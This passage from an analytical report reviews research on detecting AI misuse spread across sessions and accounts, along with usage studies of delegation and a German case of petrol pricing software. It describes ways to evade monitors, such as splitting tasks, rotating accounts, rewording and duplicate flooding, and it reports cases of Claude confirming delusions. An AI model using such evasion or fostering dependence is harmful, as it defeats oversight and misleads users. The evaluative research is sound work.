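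Caixin Global notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for the investigation, which makes the advisory weaker confirmation than the three agencies' names suggest. OpenAI's own findings add some support, since it disrupted a similar campaign that began in early July and tied parts of it to people associated with Moonshot. But Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence for that connection. Outsiders could at least look up the fake news websites in the influence cases, whereas the main evidence here is in private logs held by the accusers and the accused.

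Sources also disagree about how much the copying achieved. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory calls it the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. 李 reports that Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance even while he was attacking the model. His concession deserves some weight because he works for a competitor. On the present evidence, Anthropic has a fairly strong case that large-scale copying took place, but a much weaker one that it explains the quality of Chinese models.

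### One collector

A large volume of questions can be harmful even when most of them are innocent, but here the harm depended on one organisation collecting the answers as a training set. If 25,000 unconnected programmers had asked Claude the same 28.8 million questions, that would have been ordinary use. The collection also gave investigators somebody to look for behind the resellers and false names. The 2,000 councils' summaries go to 2,000 different planning offices and nobody collects them, so investigators would have no such organisation to look for.

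## Experiments on detecting misuse spread over many sessions

Because OpenAI and Anthropic publish no error rates and outsiders don't know which users misused the models, researchers create the misuse themselves, mix it with harmless activity and count what a detector flags. They mainly report recall (the share of attacks that the detector catches), precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm).

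Spreading a harmful task over many sessions makes it harder to detect, so most of these experiments test detectors that carry some record from one session to the next.

### A record that only grows

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) describe a detector that records what the model has produced for users and ignores the reasons they give for their requests. Users can invent respectable reasons more easily than they can disguise the output.

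Experts first write a list of capabilities and note which of them each kind of attack requires. Phishing, for example, might require a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks every capability on the list as 1 (obtained) or 0 (not obtained). Session j therefore produces a row of ones and zeros, vⱼ. Magnet combines a user's m sessions with a logical OR:

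V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₘ

A position in V is 1 if at least one session has a 1 there. Magnet raises an alarm when V contains a chosen fraction of the capabilities that any one attack requires. For example, it can report that the user has two of the three components of phishing.

An OR never turns a 1 back into a 0, so every mark stays in the record. Harmless sessions and repeated requests leave the record unchanged, and evidence from January still counts in June. But marks from mistakes and innocent work stay too. Suppose the language model wrongly marks a given capability in one harmless session out of 1,000, and these errors are independent. After 1,000 harmless sessions, the chance of a false mark for that capability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. About a quarter of users with that many sessions would have false marks for all three components of phishing. A freelance web designer might collect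 all three marks through legitimate work, without any error by the model.

### How Magnet compared with other detectors

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors. One evaluates each session separately. The other, which they call the compression detector, scores every message by how close its meaning is to descriptions of known attacks. It keeps the 20 highest-scoring messages across all of a user's sessions and passes them to a language model for a single verdict. All three detectors used the same list of capabilities and the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

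The test set contained 336 scenarios. The attacks aimed at phishing or making an incendiary weapon, and the other scenarios came from real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. Isak and Dressman report precision and recall but no false-alarm rates. They call the set balanced, and their percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases if it held 168 attacks and 168 other scenarios. The counts below and Magnet's precision are based on that assumption. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

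| Detector | Attacks caught | Recall | Precision | F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 75 of 168 | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% | 3 of 168 (1.8%) |
| Compression | 121 of 168 | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% | 7 of 168 (4.2%) |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% | 6 of 168 (3.6%) |

Keeping a record across sessions clearly helped detection. But Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compression detector, which is too small a difference to show that its kind of record is better. The false alarms are also hard to interpret, since some may have come from attackers who failed.

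The per-session detector caught 75 attacks, nearly half of those in Isak and Dressman's test, although they claim that no single conversation reveals an attack spread over many sessions. Some of the 75 may have been attacks that ran within a single session, which Isak and Dressman also generated.

Isak and Dressman say in their introduction that harmless sessions weaken the compression detector by diluting the evidence. In principle, this could happen to any detector with a limited memory. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes it in an earlier design that kept only a fixed window of recent messages, where harmless messages pushed out the harmful ones. But the compression detector keeps the messages that most resemble known attacks, so harmless messages should rarely displace important ones. Consistent with this, the F1 scores of all the detectors stayed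 fairly stable when Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to the attack scenarios.

Duplicates did much more damage. In a test on 100 attacks, the researchers repeated the messages of one session up to 25 times. The compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. The compression detector's drop was sudden. With 15 copies it still caught 71% of attacks, compared with Magnet's 62%, but with 20 copies it caught only 44%, probably because 20 copies of one suspicious message can fill all 20 places in its memory. Deleting duplicates first might remove much of this weakness.

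Magnet also relies on the assumptions that all of an attacker's sessions carry one user ID and that the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector. The Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 Claude accounts would have had 29 separate records. Magnet could also make the opposite error, combining different people's innocent work into one record because they share a company account. Isak and Dressman leave harder-to-change identifiers, such as payment details, to future research.

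### Harmless work that resembles an attack

The compression detector is adapted from one that Azarafrooz (2026) tested with a memory of 50 messages in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*. That experiment is especially useful here because half of its harmless scenarios resembled misuse. In one type, a long series of routine approvals ended with a request for one more. In the other, parallel agents each received half of an instruction. Both types were within the rules, and managers who delegate to AI agents might produce similar records every day.

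Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same scenarios with each of three different inputs, once with the original attacks and once after another model had reworded the sessions that looked suspicious by themselves.

| Input to the judge | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
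| Every message in order | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

A judge that read one session at a time caught all the original attacks, but it also flagged most of the look-alikes. After the rewording, 14 of the 26 attacks still contained at least one session that revealed the attack. A judge with access to every message did no better, although the messages fitted easily into its context window. Azarafrooz attributes this to the amount of harmless material around the attack.

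The scenarios were synthetic and all the models came from Anthropic. With only 14 look-alikes, the measured false-alarm rates could be quite different from the true ones, and Azarafrooz asks readers to treat every figure as directional rather than precise. But all three inputs produced more false alarms on look-alikes than on ordinary work, so testing a detector only on ordinary conversations will probably understate its false-alarm rate.

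### Detection across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that doesn't need a shared user ID. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then adds the request to the cluster of earlier requests closest to it in meaning, whichever accounts they came from. When a cluster contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious items together with the new request and decides whether to refuse it. Only about 1% of requests are noticeably delayed.

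The researchers hid hacking exercises among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the new system refused any part of it. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87% of attacks and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the share of attacks the new system caught fell to 66%, at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. The ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a 1.5% false-alarm rate means the new system refuses something in about 400 harmless conversations.

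Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the system. Brown and colleagues learned from this that ambiguous examples could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause many false alarms, so they deleted duplicates and showed the language model only the most suspicious items. Magnet's permanent record could have the same problem.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that appeared to do much better. The researchers collected more than 8,600 harmful goals, each with the separate requests that could serve it. They trained the detector on about 80% of these goals to give similar embeddings to requests serving the same goal. It intercepted at least one request for over 76% of the goals that were not in the training data, with a false-alarm rate below 0.2% and no information about who had sent each request.

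Bowen Sun, who led that work, then led a harder test with mostly different colleagues, reported in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The test included harmless requests for exactly the same pieces of code that the attackers needed. An adapted version of TwinGate stopped no attacks when it was allowed to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The tasks were synthetic programming problems, which may have put TwinGate at a disadvantage, but the researchers also proved a more general limit. A group that combines its answers can leave the same visible record as strangers who never share theirs, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as investigators had in the influence cases. Even a detector with perfect information about what each request supplied would have to block about 22% of the matching harmless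 requests to stop every attack.

### Rewritten messages on Telegram

Influence operations leave a different kind of record, because their posts are public but their prompts are not. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) studied how well detectors find such operations from the posts alone. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025. They built a simulation in which the language model Qwen2.5-72B imitates 100 of these channels. The simulation takes its news from real posts by 20 state-affiliated channels.

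The simulation followed the rise and fall of attention to the conflict fairly well. Its daily volume of posts on the subject correlated at 0.86 with the real volume, compared with 0.64 for a simpler statistical model. But on the first day of the Iran–Israel war, the volume of these posts only doubled in the simulation, while on Telegram it rose more than tenfold.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also wrote fictional campaigns, each run by 5 to 20 invented channels. Every channel had ordinary posts as cover and pushed an invented claim either once or four times a day. They added these campaigns first to the real messages, without publishing anything on Telegram, and then to the simulation. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

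In the real data, a detector of identical text was perfect when the campaign channels copied each other, but its score fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 when a language model wrote a new version for each channel. A detector of overlapping words scored 0.86 to 0.93 on reworded claims about named organisations, presumably because the names survived the rewording, and 0.74 to 0.80 on vague claims without distinctive names. Rewriting by a language model therefore makes copied text useless as evidence but leaves some shared wording to detect. The first detector would probably have missed "Fish Food", where one prompt produced differently worded tweets for six accounts.

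A detector that compared the meanings of posts scored 1.00 on every campaign with four posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. With one vague post a day, it still scored 0.87 to 0.94, but on average at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

The false alarm rate also varied between groups of channels. To catch 80% of the channels in the quietest campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of ordinary channels. It flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source reports and 27% of those sympathetic to Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The word-overlap detector had a different bias, and during the war it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are small, so the exact rates mean little. The differences probably arise because some channels relay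 the same news agencies and so resemble each other without secretly coordinating.

Every detector failed in the simulation. The meaning-based detector scored only about 0.6 on a campaign style it had found perfectly in the real data. This was partly because the simulated campaign channels posted more cover material, but mainly because the simulated ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as the real ones did. The same model wrote all their posts, and they reacted to the same news. Some ordinary channels also repeated a campaign's claims in their own words, and the detector mistook several of them for campaign members.

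Real people use several models and edit what they get, so this result exaggerates the problem. Still, if enough people delegate their writing to a few similar models, their independent posts may start to look coordinated and cause false alarms in searches for influence operations.

### The need for a known harm

The lesson of these experiments for the study of delegation is that a detector can recognise the parts of a harm only if somebody has described the whole. Magnet's experts listed the components of each attack, and Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet can't find an attack whose components nobody has listed. TwinGate learned from complete harmful goals, and Brown and colleagues instructed their monitor to treat hacking exercises as forbidden. Azarafrooz gave each simulated agent a written policy because detection across sessions is "meaningless without a reference policy". The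 Telegram detectors needed no description of a harm, but they measured only similarity. The researchers could tell a campaign from a group of like-minded channels because they had planted the campaign themselves.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formalises the problem by defining misuse in terms of a set H of harmful intents. A group of harmless-looking messages counts as misuse if together they carry out an intent in H. The paper calls H "unknowable in advance", though experts can at least write down part of it for phishing.

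Isak and Dressman suggest that their method could also protect users, for example by detecting a delusion that deepens over weeks of conversation. That case is closer to lawful delegation because nobody breaks a rule. Clinicians could perhaps describe the stages of such a decline, but there is no equivalent description for the councils. Somebody would have to define how little officials must read, and how few models they must share, for the result to count as a harm before a detector could add up the councils' 2,000 summaries.

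## Usage studies that measure delegation

Researchers can count acts of delegation without first defining a harm, as Anthropic has done in two large published studies of lawful use. The Anthropic Economic Index tracks what kinds of work people bring to Claude and how much of it they hand over. *Who's in Charge?* looks for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act in ways that don't reflect their own values.

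### How the Economic Index labels a conversation

Claude matches each conversation in a sample to the closest task in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. Analysts then add up the tasks by occupation, or estimate their value from the wages of people who normally do them. For its March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million from its API, all from one week in February. In a post introducing the January results, Anthropic (2026) says Claude.ai captures consumer use and the API captures mostly business use.

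The label describes the task, not the person doing it. In a survey published with the June report, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic can count how often people edit planning documents, but it cannot tell from the label whether those people are planners, builders' lawyers or angry neighbours.

Claude also sorts conversations into five interaction types, two of which count as automation. In "directive" use, the user hands over a complete task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, the user also hands over the task but comes back with corrections, such as a request to make an email more casual. In the other three types, which count as augmentation, the user works through a task with Claude, asks it to check their own work, or asks it to explain something. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact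 is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) illustrates the difference between automation and augmentation with "translate this into French" and "let's write this report together."

### The figures since 2025

The first report appeared in early 2025 and covered over four million Claude.ai conversations. Its figures below come from an online catalogue of economics papers, which lists them under a later report, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues' *Anthropic Economic Index Report* (2026). The September 2025 figures come from Anthropic's *Economic Index* and from the changes that Anthropic (2026) reported in January. The March percentage comes from PPC Land, a marketing news site.

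| Report | Automation on Claude.ai | Augmentation on Claude.ai | Business use through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 43% | 57% | – |
| September 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% automated |
| January 2026 | 45% | 52% | Still mostly automated |
| March 2026 | – | 53% | Automation down sharply |

The largest change was in directive use, which rose from 27% of Claude.ai conversations in the first report to 39% in September 2025. Automation overall rose by only six points, so feedback loops must have fallen, from roughly 16% to 10%. Anthropic also saw more requests for new programs and fewer for debugging, and suggests that users might be achieving more in a single exchange. Someone who used to ask for a letter and then correct it twice may now get what she wants from the first request, which changes how her conversation is classified even though she has delegated the same task.

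The percentages are also not quite comparable. The first pair adds up to 100 and the later pairs to 96 or 97, which suggests that the first paper left out conversations that fitted neither category. With those conversations left out throughout, automation rose from 43% to about 51%, then fell to about 46%.

Anthropic mentions changes to its products as a possible reason for the fall in late 2025. A change in who uses Claude, or for what, could also cause one. Let wₖ be the share of conversations that belong to group k, such as coding or coursework, and aₖ the automated share within that group. The overall automated share is then

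A = Σ wₖ · aₖ

and the change from one report to the next is

ΔA = Σ Δwₖ · aₖ + Σ w′ₖ · Δaₖ

where w′ₖ is the group's new share. The first sum is the effect of a different mix of conversations, and the second is the effect of people behaving differently within each group. Suppose that 60% of coding conversations are automated and 40% of all others. If coding falls from 40% to 30% of the total, automation falls from 48% to 46%, although nobody has changed how they work.

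The mix of uses changed between November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up, and coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API. The one-point rise in augmentation over those three months is therefore poor evidence that people had become more careful about delegating. The same report also used Claude to estimate how much autonomy users gave it, and that estimate rose slightly, which suggests the opposite.

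The sharp fall in API automation is probably misleading too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic. It splits one job into many small calls, and the Index labels each call as a separate task. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. That seems more likely than businesses suddenly delegating less work to Claude, especially since automated sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled their shares of API traffic in the same three months.

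Anthropic has changed its method as well. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) notes that the March report used the 2019 occupational codes and earlier reports used the 2010 codes, so comparisons of particular jobs need care. In June, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and began to report chats together with sessions in Cowork, its agent for office work. The main chapters of the June report compare automation between kinds of user but give no overall automation share that would extend the earlier series. In mid-November, the Index's page still listed 26 June as the latest update.

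The June report contains good evidence that the product affects how much people delegate. Claude rated its own freedom to make decisions in each session on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of this gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but one prompt in Claude Code. The gap shrank but did not disappear when Anthropic compared only sessions that used the same model.

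All of these figures are shares of conversations, so they can fall while the amount of delegation rises. When automation on Claude.ai fell from 49% to 45%, the number of automated conversations still increased if the total number of conversations grew by more than about 9%, but Anthropic doesn't publish that total.

Another widely reported figure has the opposite problem, because it can't fall. Axios writes that 49% of jobs can now use AI in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. Anthropic's own claim is that in 49% of jobs, people have actually brought at least a quarter of the tasks to Claude. It calls this estimate cumulative. Once a task appears in one sample, it stays in the total, like a mark in Magnet's record, even if nobody brings it to Claude again.

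In this series, I would most trust the finding that use through the API is more automated than use through chat. The gap in September 2025 was more than 25 percentage points, too large for student holidays to explain. Changes of a few points from report to report are much weaker evidence.

### What the Index would show about the councils

If the 2,000 councils asked Claude to summarise and rank their residents' comments, the Index could show that the task was becoming more common and that most of these requests were directive. Like Clio, it would not show whether officials had read the comments. One official might have a directive conversation in which she asks for a summary to attach to her report, after reading all 900 comments and forming a view. Another might read none and spend an hour asking Claude to explain what residents are upset about, which would probably count as augmentation.

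The Index would also miss much of the activity and misclassify some of it. Its API sample covers only traffic sent directly to Anthropic, so it leaves out councils whose software firm reaches Claude through another company's cloud service. A council that switched to ChatGPT would look the same as one whose officials had gone back to reading the comments themselves. A consultation tool that sends one automatic request per consultation would look fully automated, even if it displays every original comment next to the summary and officials read them.

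Nor does the Index record the councils' decisions, so it could not show whether residents had lost influence.

The June survey fills a small part of the gap by asking people about their work. Anthropic linked about 9,700 users' answers to a random sample of their own sessions. People whose use was more automated were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects, and they reported learning as much as everyone else. This is mild evidence against the worry that officials who delegate will forget how to judge a summary. But people are bad at noticing when their own skills decline, and Anthropic says the data don't rule out such a decline. The respondents were Claude users who chose to answer, and only 12% were women.

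### Checks on the labels

The outside studies that Anthropic hosted in 2026 offer a partial test, because researchers with different questions examined similar data. Anthropic reports that a team at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found people delegating consequential tasks in over half of conversations. The team defined consequential tasks as work that affects others or is hard to undo, which would presumably include ranking residents' comments. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep consequential tasks for themselves.

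The same team found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations while Claude assisted, and that they usually adapted its output instead of using it verbatim. This is compatible with the Index's less reassuring finding that almost half of Claude.ai use is automation, because a person who writes "translate this contract" has both set the direction and handed over the whole task. The question researchers ask therefore heavily influences whether readers conclude that people are in charge.

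Anthropic also warns that a poorly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can catch the error by reading the conversations. The Stanford team and the other partners tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's real traffic. Claude sorted the conversations in both the Index and the Stanford study, so both could contain the same errors.

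A comparison with another developer would be a better test, but the categories don't match. *Who's in Charge?* cites *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that people rely on AI for decisions at work. That study divides messages into asking, doing and expressing. It counts both a request to draft a letter and a request to improve one's own draft as "doing", although the Index could put the first under automation and the second under augmentation.

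Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Usage logs can't show either change because they record conversations with Claude, not companies' decisions about hiring or roles.

The other study concerns Anthropic's own staff, who are not typical but may be ahead of other workers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week, so they build tools to monitor the agents instead. If this spreads to planning departments, even conscientious officials may stop reading their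 agents' output for lack of time.

### How *Who's in Charge?* defines disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses a more worrying question than the Index. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, but this paper is about individuals. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions are misaligned with their values.

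The paper's example involves a public consultation in which someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub, which would distort her beliefs. It might press her to put economic growth above conservation, contrary to her actual values, which would distort her value judgement. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but be short of time and ask the AI to write her public comment. If the comment misstates her position, her action no longer expresses her values.

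The researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values. They compared this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. A doctor controls the patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so the potential exists even if the doctor behaves perfectly. The researchers separately looked for signs that users had actually been disempowered, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude had drafted.

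They took 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded those that seemed irrelevant, which left 110,233. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential distortion | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
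|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user outsources many decisions across their life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Potential distortion of actions, the category closest to delegation, is the rarest at the severe level but the most common at the other two levels. In a typical moderate case, a user repeatedly asks what to text a partner and sends whatever Claude writes.

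About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 3% for legal and government matters and less than 1% for software. Users in these conversations had mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts that Claude gave them.

### How far to trust the rates

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 comparisons. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is easy to reach because the scale has only four levels. A rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

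In a test on 5,000 conversations, the small model threw out about 12% of those that the full ratings would have marked as moderate or severe on at least one scale, which would make the published rates too low. Errors by the larger model could make them too high. The rate for severe distortion of beliefs corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that reached Opus 4.5, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out a false-alarm rate of that size. The researchers say their figures shouldn't be read as high-precision estimates. The rates are probably accurate enough to show that severe cases are uncommon and cluster in personal topics, but not to distinguish 1 in 1,300 from, say, 1 in 2,000.

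Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users had apparently adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice harmed them.

Some press coverage blurred this distinction. Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* reported that one in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion", but that is the rate of conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rate of apparent harm to beliefs was closer to one in 2,100. Even small percentages matter when a chatbot is widely used. The researchers calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have this severe potential.

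### A rising trend and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over this period and rose markedly around June 2025.

The researchers checked whether a change of topics could explain this, the same question the two sums above address for the Economic Index. Personal topics did become more common, but the rates also rose within them, so the change of topics can't fully explain the rise. The people in the sample may still have changed. For example, as models improved, fewer users may have clicked the thumbs down over a simple failure, leaving a larger proportion of emotional conversations. The rise also followed the release of two new Claude models, but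 it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

For each of the three kinds of distortion, users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but not when they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A developer that relied on ratings to find this problem would miss much of it, and one that trained its models to earn high ratings might make it worse. In a test on 360 invented prompts, a scoring model of the kind used in Anthropic's training neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

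### Harm to users and harm to residents

For the councils, the study's main limitation is that it looks for harm to the person in the conversation. An official who asks for a ranked summary may believe nothing false and act entirely in line with her values, while residents who aren't in the conversation might lose influence. The researchers acknowledge that their definition doesn't cover this. They describe gradual disempowerment as more structural and permanent than the situational kind, note that either could happen without the other, and leave how users disempower others through AI to future research.

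Her request might not reach the rating stage. The small model is instructed to exclude data analysis and purely technical work, and it could easily treat 900 comments in a spreadsheet as data. If the request did get through, the rating would depend on whether Opus 4.5 saw ranking comments "by importance" as a neutral summary or as a political judgement about whose concerns matter. Under the instructions, routine professional documents are rated harmless, but those that involve significant political judgements are treated as potentially distorting.

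Excluding technical work makes sense for finding people who have surrendered their judgement about their own lives, but less sense for studying aggregate delegation, where routine work is the main concern. The study's approach to lost skills has the same limitation. The researchers point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. This is true of one traveller, but if every traveller depends on the same satellites, a fault affects all of them at once, and no individual's conversation would reveal that risk.

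The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user returned the next day with the same question. In its summary, Anthropic says its safeguards have a similar weakness because they work mainly on individual exchanges, and it suggests studying disempowerment at the user level. That would mean connecting one person's sessions over time, a step towards linking accounts. It could help someone who consults Claude before every decision, but it would still reveal nothing about residents who never use Claude.

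Neither study's published rates required any linking. A developer could count councils' requests the same way and publish the trend every quarter. The trend alone would not show whether residents had been harmed.

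## Pricing software at German petrol stations

In mid-2017, many petrol stations in Germany apparently began to let software set their prices. Each owner had an ordinary business reason, and no owner needed to talk to a competitor. But where every station in a small local market adopted the software, motorists paid more. Assad, Clark and colleagues measured this joint effect in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). A count of how often people delegate could not have shown it.

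They could do so because Germany has published petrol prices since 2013. Stations must report each price change to a government unit within a minute, and websites and satnavs pass the prices on so drivers can find the cheapest pump. An earlier draft of the study, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The researchers calculated each station's margin by subtracting VAT and the wholesale price at the nearest refinery or storage site from the station's price.

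### Finding the adopters

Petrol retailers and software firms keep their contracts secret, so the researchers had to infer from the prices which stations used the software. Two of the four authors summarised the accepted version in a short article in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The article lists four markers of adoption: how often a station changes its price each day, how fast it responds to a competitor's change, how strongly it reacts to crude oil price shocks, and how strongly it reacts to local weather. Vendors advertise rapid, continuous reactions of this kind.

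For each station and marker, the researchers looked for the week in which behaviour changed most abruptly. In the simplest version of such a test, one average describes the marker before week τ and another describes it afterwards. A statistic F(τ) measures how much better two averages fit the data than one, and the best candidate for a break is

τ* = arg max F(τ)

The researchers classified a station as an adopter if its best candidates for at least two of the four markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified.

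That percentage is weak evidence by itself, because every series has a week with the highest F, even if nothing happened at the station. Two weeks picked at random from three years fall this close together about 5% of the time, and four markers make six pairs, so roughly a quarter of stations could qualify by chance. This estimate ignores the size of each break and treats the markers as independent, which they aren't. The timing is more convincing, because most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the trade press reported that the software had become widely available, whereas coincidences would be spread across all three years.

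### The brand as an instrument

Even a perfect list of adopters wouldn't be enough to isolate the software's effect on margins. An ambitious owner might buy it and raise prices for unrelated reasons, or a station might adopt it just as a nearby competitor began to struggle. The study therefore needed an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but has no other influence on the station's margin.

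They used the station's brand. Headquarters can subsidise new equipment and train staff, and it presumably doesn't base a national decision on conditions at one forecourt. Headquarters' decisions are secret too, so the researchers used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. The calculation has two steps:

adoption = a + b · (brand's share of adopters) + controls

margin = c + β · (predicted adoption) + controls

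The second step uses only the part of adoption that the brand's share predicts, so an owner's personal ambition should not bias the estimate. β is then the effect of adoption on the margin, which Clark and Ershov estimate at roughly 15%. In the 2020 draft, which used three markers and classified about 30% of stations as adopters, the estimate was 9%.

The obvious weakness is that a headquarters promoting new software may change its pricing advice in the same month. In the draft, Assad and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis with a different instrument, the quality of local broadband, because most of this software runs in the cloud and is of little use on a poor connection. The estimates were similar, though somewhat larger. A brand's pricing advice probably has little to do with the broadband in a particular village, so the agreement is reassuring.

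### One adopter or two

An average rise of 15% could still have an innocent explanation. If the software simply forecasts demand better than a manager does, a station might earn more without any loss of competition. To test this, the researchers compared markets with different numbers of stations and adopters, treating each five-digit postcode as a market. Of the 5,781 postcodes in the draft, 2,094 had a single station and 1,307 had two. The draft gives the clearest breakdown:

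| Stations in the postcode | Adopters | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | No statistically significant change |
| Two | One | No change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

The changes for two-station postcodes are relative to similar markets in which neither station adopted. Let m(0,0) be the average margin in those markets, m(1,0) the margin where one station adopted, and m(1,1) the margin where both did. The joint effect is what remains after subtracting twice the effect of a single adoption:

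[m(1,1) − m(0,0)] − 2 · [m(1,0) − m(0,0)] = 3.2 − 2 · 0 = 3.2 cents

Margins rose only where both competing stations had adopted the software. Better forecasting should also have helped stations with no competitor and stations whose competitor still set prices by hand, but margins did not rise in either kind of market.

The published version extends the comparison to postcodes with three stations and again finds that margins rise only if all the stations adopt the software. Clark and Ershov put the increase in margins at almost 40% in markets where every station adopted it, but MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which announced a talk Ershov gave after publication, gives 30%. A range of 30% to 40% seems a fair summary. In the draft, pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre where both stations adopted the software, which adds €2 to a 50-litre tank.

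The software may also have done some good. The draft found that at stations without a local competitor, the highest prices fell after adoption, but average prices did not.

### A year's delay

According to the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues see this delay as a sign of learning, because software that was simply bad at competing would have raised margins at once, while learning the benefits of not competing would take time.

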